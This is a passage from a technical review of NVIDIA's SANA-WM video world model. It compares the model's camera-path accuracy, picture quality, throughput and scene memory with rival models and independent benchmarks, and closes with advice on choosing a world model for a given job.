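| SANA-WM, full-step causal | 720p | 7.59 / 10.02 | 1.59 / 1.66 | 79.29 / 79.60 |
| SANA-WM, full-step causal with refiner | 720p | **4.50** / **8.34** | **1.39** / **1.39** | 80.62 / **81.89** |

With the refiner, SANA-WM's rotation error was less than half that of the best rival on both the Simple and Hard paths. Its translation error was 24% lower than the best rival's on the Simple paths and 16% lower on the Hard ones. Without the refiner, SANA-WM still had a lower rotation error than any rival, but its translation error on the Hard paths was about the same as those of LingBot-World and Matrix-Game 3.0.

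The Hard paths test rotation better than the Simple ones. On the Simple paths, even the blurred, nearly frozen videos from the original LTX-2.3 refiner had a lower rotation error than all four rivals, so it is hard to conclude much from a gap of a few degrees there.

Picture quality was much closer. Four of the seven measures in VBench Overall (subject consistency, background consistency, flicker and motion smoothness) measure stability from frame to frame, and two (aesthetic and imaging quality) measure how the frames look. The seventh, dynamic degree, measures movement and counts half as much as each of the others, so stability makes up 62% of the score and movement 8%. VBench Overall doesn't include how well the video matches the prompt, according to NVIDIA's guide.

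LingBot-World scored 1.2 points higher than SANA-WM on the Simple paths. The two systems tied on the Hard paths, although LingBot-World scored higher there for aesthetic quality (62.79 against 56.67), subject consistency (91.79 against 87.26) and imaging quality (72.60 against 71.38). SANA-WM tied mostly because 91% of its videos contained substantial movement, compared with 63% of LingBot-World's. Under VBench's weights, that difference adds about 2.2 points to its score. Someone who cares mainly about how the picture looks would probably prefer LingBot-World's output, even though its frames had less than half as many pixels as SANA-WM's.

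More movement isn't always better, either. On the Simple paths, SANA-WM's bidirectional model followed the requested path more closely than any other model in the paper, but only 45% of its videos counted as dynamic on VBench. Matrix-Game 3.0 reached 97.5%, with four times the rotation error. Some of the movement that raises VBench scores is therefore probably movement nobody requested.

HY-WorldPlay's low scores may reflect the length of the test more than the model's general quality. Over the first 15 seconds of the Simple paths, Zhang and colleagues measured its VBench score at 82.05, slightly above SANA-WM's 81.75.

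### Where "36 times" comes from

On eight H100s, the refined full-step causal model generated 22.0 one-minute videos an hour, while LingBot-World, the slowest rival, generated 0.6. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

| System | GPUs per clip | Videos per hour on eight H100s | Refined SANA-WM's advantage | Wait for one clip | GPU-hours per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
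| Infinite-World | 1 | 5.9 | 3.7 times | 81 minutes | 1.4 |
| LingBot-World | 8 | 0.6 | 37 times | 100 minutes | 13.3 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 8 | 1.1 | 20 times | 55 minutes | 7.3 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 8 | 3.1 | 7.1 times | 19 minutes | 2.6 |
| SANA-WM, full-step causal with refiner | 1 | 22.0 | n/a | 22 minutes | 0.36 |

(The ratio for LingBot-World comes to 37 instead of 36 because the published rates are rounded.)

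SANA-WM's speed advantage depends mostly on which rival it is compared with. The advantage is 3.7 times over Infinite-World, the fastest of the four, and 7.1 times over Matrix-Game 3.0, the only one at the same resolution. LingBot-World is still a reasonable comparison because it was the closest rival in picture quality. It ran at only 480p because a minute of video at 720p was too demanding for the team's eight GPUs, so the 36-fold gap would be wider at equal resolution.

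Throughput also differs from how fast a model makes a single video. SANA-WM runs on one GPU, so eight GPUs can make eight clips at once, while LingBot-World uses all eight for one clip. Someone with eight H100s who wants a single video would get it 4.6 times sooner from SANA-WM than from LingBot-World, and slightly sooner still from Matrix-Game 3.0. The throughput figure is the relevant one for someone who wants hundreds of videos or has only one GPU.

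All of these rates are for slow, undistilled models. SANA-WM, LingBot-World and HY-WorldPlay also have distilled versions, and comparing those could give quite a different ratio.

### Returning to an earlier view

Most rival models lost some scene consistency or picture quality over the minute. The benchmark measures the two separately. For consistency, it compares pairs of generated frames where the requested path returns to nearly the same viewpoint, using at most the five closest pairs per scene. The earlier frame in each pair serves as the reference, so the test needs no real video of the place. *Addressable Memory for Video World Models* (2026) uses the same idea in another benchmark, LoopBench.

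For picture quality, the software subtracts VBench's imaging-quality score for the last ten seconds from the score for the first ten.

| System | PSNR, Simple / Hard (dB, higher is better) | SSIM, Simple / Hard (higher is better) | LPIPS, Simple / Hard (lower is better) | Drop in imaging quality, Simple / Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-World | 12.60 / 12.04 | 0.284 / 0.248 | 0.595 / 0.617 | 6.72 / 4.16 |
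| LingBot-World | **14.59** / 14.08 | **0.366** / **0.332** | **0.394** / **0.436** | **0.04** / 0.58 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 12.83 / 13.72 | 0.321 / 0.328 | 0.616 / 0.654 | 23.59 / 25.88 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 12.29 / 12.17 | 0.326 / 0.317 | 0.553 / 0.556 | 2.41 / 0.32 |
| SANA-WM, full-step causal | 14.16 / 14.10 | 0.333 / 0.327 | 0.458 / 0.469 | 3.79 / 3.09 |
| SANA-WM, full-step causal with refiner | 14.46 / **14.80** | 0.292 / 0.312 | 0.479 / 0.458 | 1.17 / **0.31** |

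A PSNR of 14 decibels is low. With pixel values from 0 to 255, PSNR depends on the typical difference $e$ between matching pixels (the root mean square):

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{e}, \qquad e = \frac{255}{10^{14/20}} \approx 51$$

Corresponding pixels therefore differ by about a fifth of the full range. Two unrelated pictures with the same average brightness and a pixel standard deviation of 60 would typically differ by about 85, which gives 9.6 decibels. When SANA-WM returns to a place, its frames match the earlier ones more closely than that, but they are far from identical.

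Even a model with perfect memory wouldn't produce identical frames, because two views count as a pair if the camera positions are less than 0.5 metres apart and the directions differ by less than 20 degrees. At a focal length of 640 pixels, a 20-degree turn moves the centre of the image by 233 pixels, nearly a fifth of its width. Moving the camera half a metre sideways shifts an object two metres away by another 160 pixels. The closest pairs probably match better than this, but Zhu and colleagues don't report what a perfect model would score, so readers can't tell how much of the difference between paired frames comes from forgetting.

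The pairs also come from the requested path rather than the path the camera actually took. If the camera has drifted by 10 degrees on the second visit, the frames will differ even if the model has reproduced the room exactly. *SceneMemBench* (2026) notes a related problem with having models generate the whole sequence. They may take different routes, and their images may degrade by different amounts before the return, so the test doesn't compare their memories on equal terms. That benchmark instead starts every model from the same recorded history and compares the result with reference views.

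Blur can also raise PSNR without any improvement in memory. Halving the contrast of both frames halves the difference between them, which adds 6 decibels. This may be why HY-WorldPlay scores a respectable 13.72 decibels on the Hard paths even though its picture is poor and it comes last on LPIPS.

The ranking also depends on the measure. The paper's main text highlights PSNR, on which refined SANA-WM comes second on the Simple paths and first on the Hard ones. On SSIM, it falls behind LingBot-World, HY-WorldPlay and Matrix-Game 3.0 on both sets. LingBot-World leads on SSIM and LPIPS on both sets and on PSNR for the Simple paths, so it has the better claim to the strongest scene memory in this comparison. The averages also combine short and long gaps between visits, and Chen and colleagues later found in the HLA-WM paper that SANA-WM's consistency falls as the gap grows.

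The drop in imaging quality is easier to interpret. On the Simple paths, HY-WorldPlay's score fell from 70.08 to 46.50, while refined SANA-WM's fell from 73.37 to 72.21. But Zhang and colleagues warn that a small drop can also mean the picture was mediocre throughout. On the Hard paths, Matrix-Game 3.0 and refined SANA-WM had almost the same drop, but SANA-WM scored about four points higher at both the start and the end.

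A model's imaging score can hold steady while the scene changes, because a street could gradually turn into a different street without losing sharpness. *WorldMemBench* (2026) tested nine models, including SANA-WM, and found that the model with the best imaging scores on the benchmark's rotation paths did not have the best memory.

### What chunk-by-chunk generation costs

The paper's main results cover only models that generate video in chunks. The most accurate version of SANA-WM, which is bidirectional, appears in a separate comparison in the appendix. Neither model in that comparison uses the refiner.

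| Measure | Paths | Bidirectional model | Full-step causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation error (degrees) | Simple | 3.11 | 7.59 |
| | Hard | 3.17 | 10.02 |
| Translation error | Simple | 1.08 | 1.59 |
| | Hard | 1.08 | 1.66 |
| VBench Overall | Simple | 79.39 | 79.29 |
| | Hard | 80.18 | 79.60 |
| Drop in imaging quality | Simple | 2.25 | 3.79 |
| | Hard | 2.13 | 3.09 |
| Videos per hour on eight H100s | Both | 29.5 | 24.1 |

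Generating in chunks more than doubled the rotation error on the Simple paths and more than tripled it on the Hard ones. It also made the picture degrade somewhat faster. The VBench Overall score barely changed, which shows that it is a poor measure of camera control.

The bidirectional model was almost equally accurate on both sets, so the larger turns of the Hard paths don't seem to be a problem in themselves. The problem appears when the model has to finalize each chunk before generating the next, and small errors can then add up. If each of 40 chunks added an independent error of one degree, the total would typically be about six degrees. The comparison doesn't separate this buildup of errors from the causal model's inability to adjust early frames to later ones, or show whether more training would narrow the gap.

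On return visits, the causal model had a slightly higher PSNR (14.16 against 13.74 decibels on the Simple paths), but the bidirectional model did better on SSIM and LPIPS. These differences are too small to be a good basis for choosing between the two models.

Even without the refiner, the bidirectional model followed the camera path more accurately than the causal model did with it. If camera accuracy is the priority, the causal model is worth choosing only when the user needs to steer while the video is being generated.

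### How far to trust the comparison

Zhu and colleagues designed both the model and the benchmark, and used Pi3X to label training videos, prepare the test and evaluate the results. Haoyi Zhu and Tong He also co-wrote the paper behind Pi3X's model family. This isn't improper, but a model trained on videos labelled with Pi3X might share Pi3X's errors and so score too high.

The training labels are probably not a serious problem for rotation. Pi3X supplied depth or scale for them, while the camera directions came from ViPE's solver or the original datasets.

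The lens estimates are less of a concern than in a test with photographs, because a generated picture has no true focal length to get wrong. They could still put some rival models at a disadvantage. Suppose Pi3X estimates a focal length of 800 pixels for a picture and the camera path includes a 10-degree turn. SANA-WM receives that estimate and should move the middle of the picture by 141 pixels. A model that doesn't accept a focal length, and behaves as if it were 640 pixels, would move it by 113 pixels. If Pi3X uses 800 again when measuring the video, it will measure that turn as 8 degrees. Repeating the measurement with an unrelated tool would show whether this matters, but the paper has no such check.

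The team also converted each camera path into whatever controls a competing model accepts, including discrete action labels. Zhang and colleagues list Matrix-Game 3.0 as accepting keyboard commands but not continuous paths, so part of its error may come from turning a smooth curve into key presses. LingBot-World accepts continuous paths, so its errors of 10.47 and 18.99 degrees are the fairest comparison with SANA-WM's 4.50 and 8.34.

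The tests used one video per scene and no repeated runs, so small differences could be due to chance, including the 1.2-point VBench gap and most of the PSNR differences. Chance is a much less likely explanation for SANA-WM's lead in rotation, which is large on both sets.

The design also has strengths. All the models started from the same pictures, prompts and underlying paths. Each ran at its own frame rate, and the team matched frames by time. For a model that generates 24 frames a second, they compared frame 720 with the view requested at 30 seconds. The paper also reports the measures on which LingBot-World wins, and other research teams have since used the benchmark for their own models.

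Outsiders can test a new model on the same scenes, but they can't fully check the published comparison. The public release leaves out the rival models' videos and converted controls, and NVIDIA's guide gives only placeholder locations for the scoring scripts. The guide's example run also uses the bidirectional model with the refiner. The paper reports no scores for that combination, so running the example would not reproduce the 4.50-degree result.

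## What independent tests found

Zhu and colleagues published no accuracy figures for the distilled streaming model, the fastest version of SANA-WM. Two outside groups have since run it on SANA-WM-Bench. With the block-by-block refiner, they measured rotation errors of about 18 and 21 degrees on the Simple paths, compared with 4.5 degrees in the original paper for the slower full-step causal model. The gap shows how much less accurate the fast version is, not a failure to replicate the original result.

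Most of the testers had something to gain from the result. Zhang and colleagues tested SANA-WM as a rival to their own model, EchoWM. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldCrafter*, tested it as a rival to a model from Tencent. Chen and colleagues have no competing generator, but they built HLA-WM, an add-on for SANA-WM that looks more useful the more SANA-WM forgets. *WorldRoamBench* only measures models, although its lead authors work at Alibaba, which has its own world model, Happy Oyster.

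| Test | Version of SANA-WM | Material |
|---|---|---|
| EchoWM, on SANA-WM-Bench | Almost certainly the distilled streaming model, with and without the block-by-block refiner | 160 one-minute paths |
| EchoWM, on WBench | Four-step causal model | 158 navigation tasks |
| HLA-WM | Distilled streaming model, with no refiner and with each kind of refiner | 160 one-minute paths, plus 547 samples from a memory test called MBench-A |
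| WorldCrafter | Full-step model with refiner | 725 videos of 528 to 1,648 frames |
| WorldRoamBench | Bidirectional and causal models | More than 1,000 cases of 10 to 60 seconds |

### The streaming model on NVIDIA's benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested the official four-step streaming model with three latent frames per chunk. Zhang and colleagues don't name the weights behind their one-minute causal results, but the scores show that they also used the four-step model. Without a refiner, their PSNR on return visits was 9.19 decibels on the Simple paths and 9.26 on the Hard ones. The HLA-WM tests gave 9.18 and 9.37, while the full-step causal model had scored above 14 on both sets.

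| Generator | Refiner | Tested for | Rotation error, Simple / Hard (degrees) | Translation error, Simple / Hard | PSNR on return visits, Simple / Hard (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-step causal | None | NVIDIA's paper | 7.59 / 10.02 | 1.59 / 1.66 | 14.16 / 14.10 |
| Full-step causal | Yes | NVIDIA's paper | 4.50 / 8.34 | 1.39 / 1.39 | 14.46 / 14.80 |
| Streaming | None | EchoWM | 15.36 / 18.72 | 2.29 / 2.01 | 9.19 / 9.26 |
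| Streaming | None | HLA-WM | 19.70 / 20.38 | 2.26 / 2.00 | 9.18 / 9.37 |
| Streaming | Block by block | EchoWM | 17.88 / 23.79 | 2.22 / 1.93 | 14.41 / 13.89 |
| Streaming | Block by block | HLA-WM | 20.93 / 25.63 | 2.16 / 2.01 | 14.44 / 14.12 |
| Streaming | Whole clip | HLA-WM | 11.38 / 13.17 | 1.99 / 1.66 | 13.04 / 13.05 |

The two groups agree closely on translation error and return visits. The rotation errors they report for what seems to be the same model differ by up to 4.3 degrees, perhaps because of different random noise or settings. A gap of three or four degrees between papers therefore means little, but the gap between 4.5 and 18 degrees is much too large to explain this way. At a focal length of 640 pixels, an 18-degree error shifts an object in the middle of the picture by about 210 pixels, or a sixth of the picture's width.

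Indoor scenes account for much of the error. In the HLA-WM tests, the unrefined model was off by an average of 38.7 degrees in the 20 indoor scenes of the Simple set, compared with 11 to 17 degrees in the other three categories. Without the indoor scenes, the overall average would fall from 19.7 to 13.4 degrees. Indoor rooms may be harder to keep consistent, but the measurement could also be less reliable there. The benchmark shortens its paths to fit small rooms, and a shorter path provides less data for the alignment.

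On return visits, the unrefined streaming model did no better than chance by one rough standard. Its PSNR was about 9.2 decibels, slightly below the 9.6 calculated earlier for two unrelated pictures. Forgetting is only part of the reason, because a camera that is 20 degrees off may not have returned to the same view.

The block-by-block refiner raised this PSNR by about five decibels, but it probably didn't restore much of the forgotten scene, because it works from only its reference frame and about five seconds of refined video. LPIPS, which reflects perceived similarity better than PSNR does, improved only from 0.63 to 0.57 on the Simple paths. The refiner may have mostly evened out differences in brightness and colour, which PSNR penalizes heavily.

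The video stays sharp even as the camera and the scene drift. Zhang and colleagues found that the refined streaming video had slightly better imaging quality in its last ten seconds than in its first ten.

The same comparison included three other causal models. EchoWM's four-step version had rotation errors of 5.0 degrees on the Simple paths and 14.2 on the Hard ones. Alaya-EVOKE had 9.9 and 20.1, and LingBot-World-v2 had 22.5 and 34.4. SANA-WM clearly beat LingBot-World-v2 and, without its refiner, was slightly ahead of Alaya-EVOKE on the Hard paths. EchoWM's errors suggest that a model can generate video in four steps and still follow a path fairly well, although EchoWM builds on LTX-2.3, a much larger model than SANA-WM's generator.

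### Where the extra error comes from

The tests that gave 4.5 and 21 degrees differ in at least three ways. The streaming model takes four denoising steps instead of 60, its softmax layers see only a short window of recent frames, and its refiner works in blocks. Nobody has tested the first two changes separately, but the HLA-WM results make it possible to separate their combined effect from that of the refiner change.

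In May, Zhu and colleagues listed a streaming refiner as future work, so their 4.5 degrees probably came from refining the whole clip at once. If so, the error builds up as follows:

| Change | Rotation error, Simple | Rotation error, Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Full-step causal model, whole-clip refiner | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| Replace the generator with the streaming model | 11.4 (+6.9) | 13.2 (+4.8) |
| Replace the refiner with the block-by-block one | 20.9 (+9.5) | 25.6 (+12.5) |

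By this count, the block-by-block refiner accounts for 58% of the increase on the Simple paths and 72% on the Hard ones. But the count understates the damage from distillation, because the whole-clip refiner hides some of it. With no refiner, the streaming model's error was 12.1 degrees higher than the full-step model's on the Simple paths and 10.4 degrees higher on the Hard ones. The whole-clip refiner removed 7 to 8 degrees of the streaming model's error, while the block-by-block refiner added between 1 and 5 degrees in the two groups' tests.

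A likely reason is that the whole-clip refiner can adjust every frame to fit the rest of the minute. The block-by-block refiner finalizes each block with only a few seconds of context, so it can carry an error forward but can't go back and correct it. In the disagreement about how to run the refiner, lawrence-cj described whole clips as unlike its training data, yet whole-clip refining nearly halved the rotation error. The whole-clip refiner is therefore worth trying, even with the streaming model, for people who need an accurate path and don't need to watch live.

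A real replication would require running the full-step causal weights on the same benchmark. Zhang and colleagues include that model in another one-minute comparison, but every figure matches NVIDIA's unrefined results exactly, so they seem to have copied the numbers instead of running the model themselves.

The choice of SANA-WM's unrefined results also makes EchoWM's lead look larger. On the Simple paths, EchoWM's slow version had a rotation error of 3.2 degrees, well below the 7.6 listed for SANA-WM but not far below the refined 4.5. On the Hard paths, its error of 12.1 degrees was worse than SANA-WM's with or without the refiner. EchoWM's slow version also isn't causal. It generates four overlapping 241-frame pieces, each as a whole, so SANA-WM's bidirectional model is arguably a fairer comparison. NVIDIA measured that model's error at 3.1 degrees on the Simple paths and 3.2 on the Hard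 ones.

A shorter test in the same paper provides the best outside support for SANA-WM's camera control. Over the first 15 seconds of the Hard paths, SANA-WM had a rotation error of 1.2 degrees, the lowest of six models. EchoWM's error was 1.7 degrees, and the other four had errors of at least 6 degrees. The result is more convincing because Zhang and colleagues had reason to highlight any weakness in SANA-WM, but they don't specify which version they tested.

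### How the streaming model forgets

Chen and colleagues traced the poor return visits to the GDN layers, which summarize the past in a matrix of fixed size. Each chunk of video multiplies the existing matrix by a transition $A$ and adds new content $B$. By the end of chunk $j$, the content that chunk $i$ wrote has become

$$B_i\,A_{i+1}A_{i+2}\cdots A_j$$

They measured the average size of this product of transitions. In their main example, the camera leaves a place in chunk 3, travels a large loop and returns in chunk 35. By then, the product has fallen to 0.0416, so only about 4% of the original record's strength remains. The new video of the place differs substantially from the old one.

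If the record weakened equally at each of the 32 transitions, it would keep about 90.5% of its strength each time. Its strength would halve about every seven chunks, or about every ten seconds.

Some loss is hard to avoid because every new scene has to share a fixed-size matrix with the old ones. The decay gate and the delta rule weaken old content to make room, even if the camera will return to that place 40 seconds later. The streaming model's softmax layers can't make up for this, because by default they attend only to the first latent frame and the last three seconds.

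The 4% figure comes from a single path that the HLA-WM team chose as an illustration, and it measures signal strength, not how much of the scene a viewer would recognize. Removing these updates gives better evidence that they cause the forgetting.

### Skipping the chunks in between

HLA-WM changes how the model uses its memory without retraining it. When the model finishes a chunk, HLA-WM stores that chunk's transition and new content separately. For each new chunk, it then builds a fresh memory from a few of the stored ones:

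1. It spreads a 7-by-7 grid of points across each camera view and places each point at three distances, based on the typical depth of the scene.
2. For each earlier chunk, it calculates what share of these points the new chunk's cameras could see, and the reverse. The average of the two shares is the overlap score.
3. It selects the earlier chunk with the highest score, along with the very first chunk and the most recent one. If the camera's direction of travel changes by at least 25 degrees within the new chunk, it keeps the three most recent chunks instead of one.
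4. It puts the selected chunks in their original order and applies their updates one after another, as if the others had never happened.

Suppose chunk 3 writes the value 10 to memory and each later chunk keeps 90.5% of it. By chunk 35, the original model has 0.42 left. If HLA-WM rebuilds the memory from chunks 0, 3 and 34, only chunk 34 reduces the value, so 9.05 remains.

The softmax layers use the same selected chunks, while the camera branch and the convolutions keep their normal history. The overlap score uses only the camera path and a typical depth, so it does not account for walls. Two cameras in neighbouring rooms could get a high score even though neither can see what the other sees.

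Chen and colleagues tested what causes the forgetting by removing parts of HLA-WM. On the Hard paths without a refiner, the full method raised the PSNR on return visits from 9.37 to 10.11 decibels. The score fell to 9.61 when they put back only the transitions of the skipped chunks, and to 9.64 when they put back only the content. Either change removed about two-thirds of the gain. The forgetting therefore comes from both the fading of the old scene and clutter from unrelated scenes. A slower decay gate alone probably wouldn't solve the problem, because the matrix would also accumulate more clutter.

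Choosing chunks by camera view mattered less than having some old chunks. In a test with up to six stored chunks, evenly spaced ones gave a PSNR of 9.91 decibels and a rotation error of 12.3 degrees. Choosing chunks by how much their camera views overlapped gave 10.00 decibels and the same rotation error. Using only the six most recent chunks was much worse, at 9.29 decibels and 27.7 degrees. In a one-minute video, a few evenly spaced chunks cover most of the scene. Choosing by camera view should matter more in longer videos, but these tests don't go beyond a minute.

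### What HLA-WM improves, and where a refiner undoes it

HLA-WM's headline gains of 0.74 decibels and 28.5% less rotation error are averages over the Simple and Hard paths, without a refiner. Refining the video reduces them:

| Refiner | Paths | Rotation error, original | Rotation error, HLA-WM | Change | Gain in PSNR on return visits (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Simple | 19.70 | 13.59 | −31% | 0.73 |
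| | Hard | 20.38 | 15.09 | −26% | 0.74 |
| Block by block | Simple | 20.93 | 20.29 | −3% | 0.38 |
| | Hard | 25.63 | 22.02 | −14% | 0.35 |
| Whole clip | Simple | 11.38 | 8.88 | −22% | 0.52 |
| | Hard | 13.17 | 10.53 | −20% | 0.46 |

The block-by-block refiner removes nearly all of the improvement in camera control on the Simple paths, where translation error rises slightly, from 2.16 to 2.19. In the nature scenes of that set, HLA-WM raises rotation error from 13.3 to 15.8 degrees. The whole-clip refiner keeps most of the improvement, with exceptions such as the game-style scenes of the Hard set, where rotation error rises from 8.1 to 9.1 degrees.

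The improvement on return visits is more dependable. It appeared with every refiner setting on both sets of paths, and in all four parts of MBench-A. It was generally larger when more time had passed between visits, as expected if HLA-WM reduces forgetting. For visits less than ten seconds apart, HLA-WM made LPIPS slightly worse.

The two kinds of attention layer have to use the same history. In the HLA-WM tests, rebuilding only the GDN memory and leaving the softmax layers alone raised the rotation error on the Hard paths with the whole-clip refiner from 13.2 to 33.0 degrees. However, changing only the softmax history gave a lower error than the full method on the unrefined Hard paths (13.4 degrees compared with 15.1). Much of the improvement in camera control may therefore come from giving the softmax layers an older view to refer to.

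Retrieving five chunks instead of the default one lowered the unrefined Hard error further, to 11.5 degrees, but reduced PSNR on return visits from 10.11 to 9.89 decibels. Someone who cares more about path accuracy than about return visits might prefer five.

HLA-WM slows generation by at most 1.6%. Its stored history takes 2.15 GiB for a minute of video and grows with every chunk, so an hour would take about 129 GiB at the same rate. The 2.15 GiB probably covers only the GDN summaries. The softmax layers also use the keys and values of whichever old chunk HLA-WM selects, and storing these for a full minute takes up to 4.8 GB by the earlier estimate. Very long sessions would require a way to discard or merge old chunks.

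HLA-WM reduces the problem, but even with it and the whole-clip refiner, the streaming model's rotation error on the Simple paths is about twice that of NVIDIA's refined full-step model.

### The full-step model on unfamiliar paths

Yu and colleagues tested the slower, refined version of SANA-WM on their own scenes. They collected 145 starting pictures, more than half of them centered on a moving subject, and gave each picture five camera paths. At SANA-WM's 16 frames a second, the paths last from 33 to 103 seconds, so the longest go well beyond the one-minute clips the model trained on. The team recovered the camera's movement with VGGT-Ω, which makes the test a useful check on NVIDIA's results, since those depend on Pi3X throughout.

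SANA-WM did well on picture quality but was only average at following the path:

| Measure | SANA-WM | Rank among 10 models | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation error (degrees) | 23.5 | 6th | 13.5 |
| Translation error | 1.74 | 4th | 1.48 |
| PSNR on return visits (dB) | 13.1 | 4th | 20.9 |
| LPIPS on return visits | 0.553 | 6th | 0.186 |
| VBench Overall | 80.8 | 3rd | 81.9 |
| Aesthetic quality | 63.5 | 1st | 63.5 |

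Two of the ten models are versions of WorldCrafter, and they have the best result on every measure in the table except aesthetic quality. The comparison favoured SANA-WM by running five of its seven rivals from other teams in their faster, distilled versions. But it also shrank every video to 640 by 384 pixels before scoring, which removed one of SANA-WM's strengths, its high resolution.

The rotation error of 23.5 degrees is hard to compare directly with NVIDIA's figures because the independent test used different paths and a different measuring tool. To show how these changes affected other models, the table compares their rotation errors with earlier results on the Hard paths of SANA-WM-Bench, matching versions as closely as the papers allow.

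| Model | SANA-WM-Bench, Hard | WorldCrafter's paths |
|---|---|---|
| HY-WorldPlay | 35.5 | 34.1 |
| LingBot-World-v2 | 34.4 | 30.6 |
| Alaya-EVOKE | 20.1 | 26.0 |
| EchoWM, four-step | 14.2 | 21.5 |
| SANA-WM, full-step with refiner | 8.3 | 23.5 |

The first two models did slightly better on the new paths, and the next two did 30% to 50% worse. SANA-WM's error nearly tripled. This is the strongest evidence so far that its lead in camera control depends partly on NVIDIA's benchmark. The new paths may be too long or too fast for SANA-WM, moving subjects may increase its error, or measuring with Pi3X may have favored a model whose training data also relied on Pi3X. Yu and colleagues don't break down the errors by length or scene or say whether they used the causal or the bidirectional full-step model, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

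NVIDIA's paper didn't indicate what a model with a good memory would score on return visits, so SANA-WM's 14 decibels could have been close to the practical limit. WorldCrafter's fast version scored 20.9 decibels on its own test. That score isn't directly comparable with NVIDIA's because the two tests use different pairs of frames and resolutions, but SANA-WM scored nearly eight decibels lower than WorldCrafter on the same videos, so much of the mismatch between its visits is avoidable. WorldCrafter, like HLA-WM, chooses which old frames to use according to the camera's view, which supports the idea that a model should select past frames by place as well as by time.

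### Simple commands and physical plausibility

WBench tests whether models respond correctly to simple navigation commands such as "turn left", which is a less strict test than following an exact path. Zhang and colleagues report results for 22 systems on its navigation tasks. The four-step version of SANA-WM averaged 76.0 out of 100 and tied for 15th place. The scores were fairly close, ranging from 73.9 to 81.7, with EchoWM first.

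SANA-WM's best ranking was eighth, for interaction, with a score of 82.2. The distilled model thus responds reasonably well to commands, even though it strays from a precise path. It ranked 17th for consistency, with 80.7, and its 61.9 for physical plausibility was the second-lowest score. The low physics score fits with how the model follows the requested camera path even through a wall.

*WorldRoamBench* tests similar abilities over longer runs. For every four frames, it uses the camera movement to infer which keys the video appears to follow, then compares them with the keys the test sent. This catches a model that ignores a command and later overcompensates, which an average over the whole path can hide. Its memory test is less sensitive to camera errors than NVIDIA's. It builds a 3D point cloud from the outward journey and another from the return, aligns them and measures how well they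 agree, rather than comparing two frames that should match.

No model tested, including both versions of SANA-WM, did reliably well in all four of the benchmark's areas (following actions, visual quality, physics and memory). Across the models tested, memory deteriorated most as videos became longer, and models often moved in the right direction but passed through solid obstacles.

### What the tests agree on

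The evidence is strongest for the distilled streaming model, because two groups measured it on the same scenes and got similar results. It responds to commands and stays sharp for a minute, but it strays far from a specified path and often fails to recreate places the camera has left. The whole-clip refiner makes the path much more accurate, but the block-by-block refiner makes it less accurate.

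Yu and colleagues, like NVIDIA, found that the full-step model with the refiner produces picture quality close to the best available. SANA-WM ranked first for camera control in NVIDIA's test but sixth in Yu and colleagues' test. The bidirectional model may be the most accurate of all, but so far only NVIDIA has measured its error, which was about three degrees over a full minute.

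## Choosing a world model for a given job

SANA-WM is well suited to generating video along a planned camera route through a picture, but poorly suited to testing a robot. Its main alternatives in December 2026 are World Labs' Atlas, Runway's GWM Worlds 2, and two other NVIDIA projects, Lyra 2.0 and Cosmos 3. The four open rivals in NVIDIA's benchmark are also still available, but they all followed camera paths less accurately than SANA-WM in that benchmark.

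| Model | What the user controls | Output | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-WM | Camera path | Up to a minute of 720p video | Downloadable weights |
| Atlas | Camera path and the placement of reference pictures | Up to a minute of 1440p video, or a 3D scene | Hosted service, charged in credits |
| GWM Worlds 2 | Camera and typed actions | 720p video with sound, no preset length | Research preview |
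| Lyra 2.0 | Camera path | Video and a 3D scene | Downloadable weights and training code |
| Cosmos 3 simulation models | Robot actions, or the output of a physics simulator | Camera video | Downloadable weights |

### A planned camera move through a still scene

A planned shot needs an accurate camera path and a good picture, but not fast generation. This is the job SANA-WM does best, because the user can set the whole path in advance and run the bidirectional model, the most accurate version in NVIDIA's tests. Its 16 frames a second are a drawback for film, which normally uses 24, because an editor would have to generate the missing frames with other software.

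World Labs' Atlas also takes exact camera positions as input. *Atlas* (2026) lists a maximum of one minute of video at 1440p, which in widescreen has about four times as many pixels as SANA-WM's output.

The number of starting pictures may matter more than the resolution. SANA-WM takes one picture and generates everything outside it, while Atlas takes several and assigns each a position in 3D space. In one of World Labs' examples, Atlas generates an aerial view from a single photo of a garden, and only the garden is accurate. A second photo adds the real cottage next door, and a third adds the main house, which makes the whole scene accurate. A director with three photos of a location can therefore use Atlas to control what the camera shows at the end of a move, whereas with SANA-WM the director can only generate more clips and pick one.

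World Labs opened Atlas on 12 November after an early-access period, with web tools and an interface for developers. The Chinese technology site ifanr tried it the next day (*李飞飞最新世界模型正式开放*, 2026). New users got 10,000 free credits, enough for 200 single frames at 50 credits each in Viewfinder, the tool for planning camera paths, or two complete 3D scenes at 5,000 each. ifanr advises users to select the United States or Canada as their region.

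The description of the camera control as "pixel-perfect" comes from World Labs, the company that makes the product. Foroudian (2026), in *World Labs Atlas for 3D world creation*, found no full official price list or clear performance figures, and recommended starting with a small project.

Atlas looks like the better choice for a single high-resolution shot, or when the user has several photos of a real location. SANA-WM makes more sense for someone who needs hundreds of clips, can't upload their photos to another company, or wants to modify the model. Its weights are licensed for commercial use, but some components it needs have separate licences.

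### Searching first and refining later

A good shot may take many attempts. Zhu and colleagues suggest trying camera paths with the base generator alone, then running only the promising videos through the refiner. If the generator takes time $g$ per clip and the refiner takes $r$, refining only $k$ of $N$ clips saves this share of the GPU time:

$$\text{saving} = \left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)\frac{r}{g+r}$$

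The table applies the formula to 20 clips of which the user keeps two, using timings from earlier sections.

| Setup | Generating one clip | Refining one clip | Refining all 20 | Refining two | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-step causal model, H100 | 19.9 min | 1.9 min | 7.3 hours | 6.7 hours | 8% |
| Streaming model with whole-clip refiner, H200 | 43 s | 82 s | 42 min | 17 min | 59% |
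| Bidirectional model in lawrence-cj's code, H100 with offloading, 50-second clips at 30 steps | 5.5 min | 31 min | 12.2 hours | 2.9 hours | 76% |

The workflow saves little time with the full-step causal model, because generation takes over 90% of that model's running time. It saves a lot of time when the generator is fast or when limited memory slows the refiner. The refiner works on latents, so the user should save those for every candidate, along with the video files.

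Choosing clips before refining them also risks discarding one that would have come out well, because the whole-clip refiner can bring a slightly off-course camera closer to the requested path.

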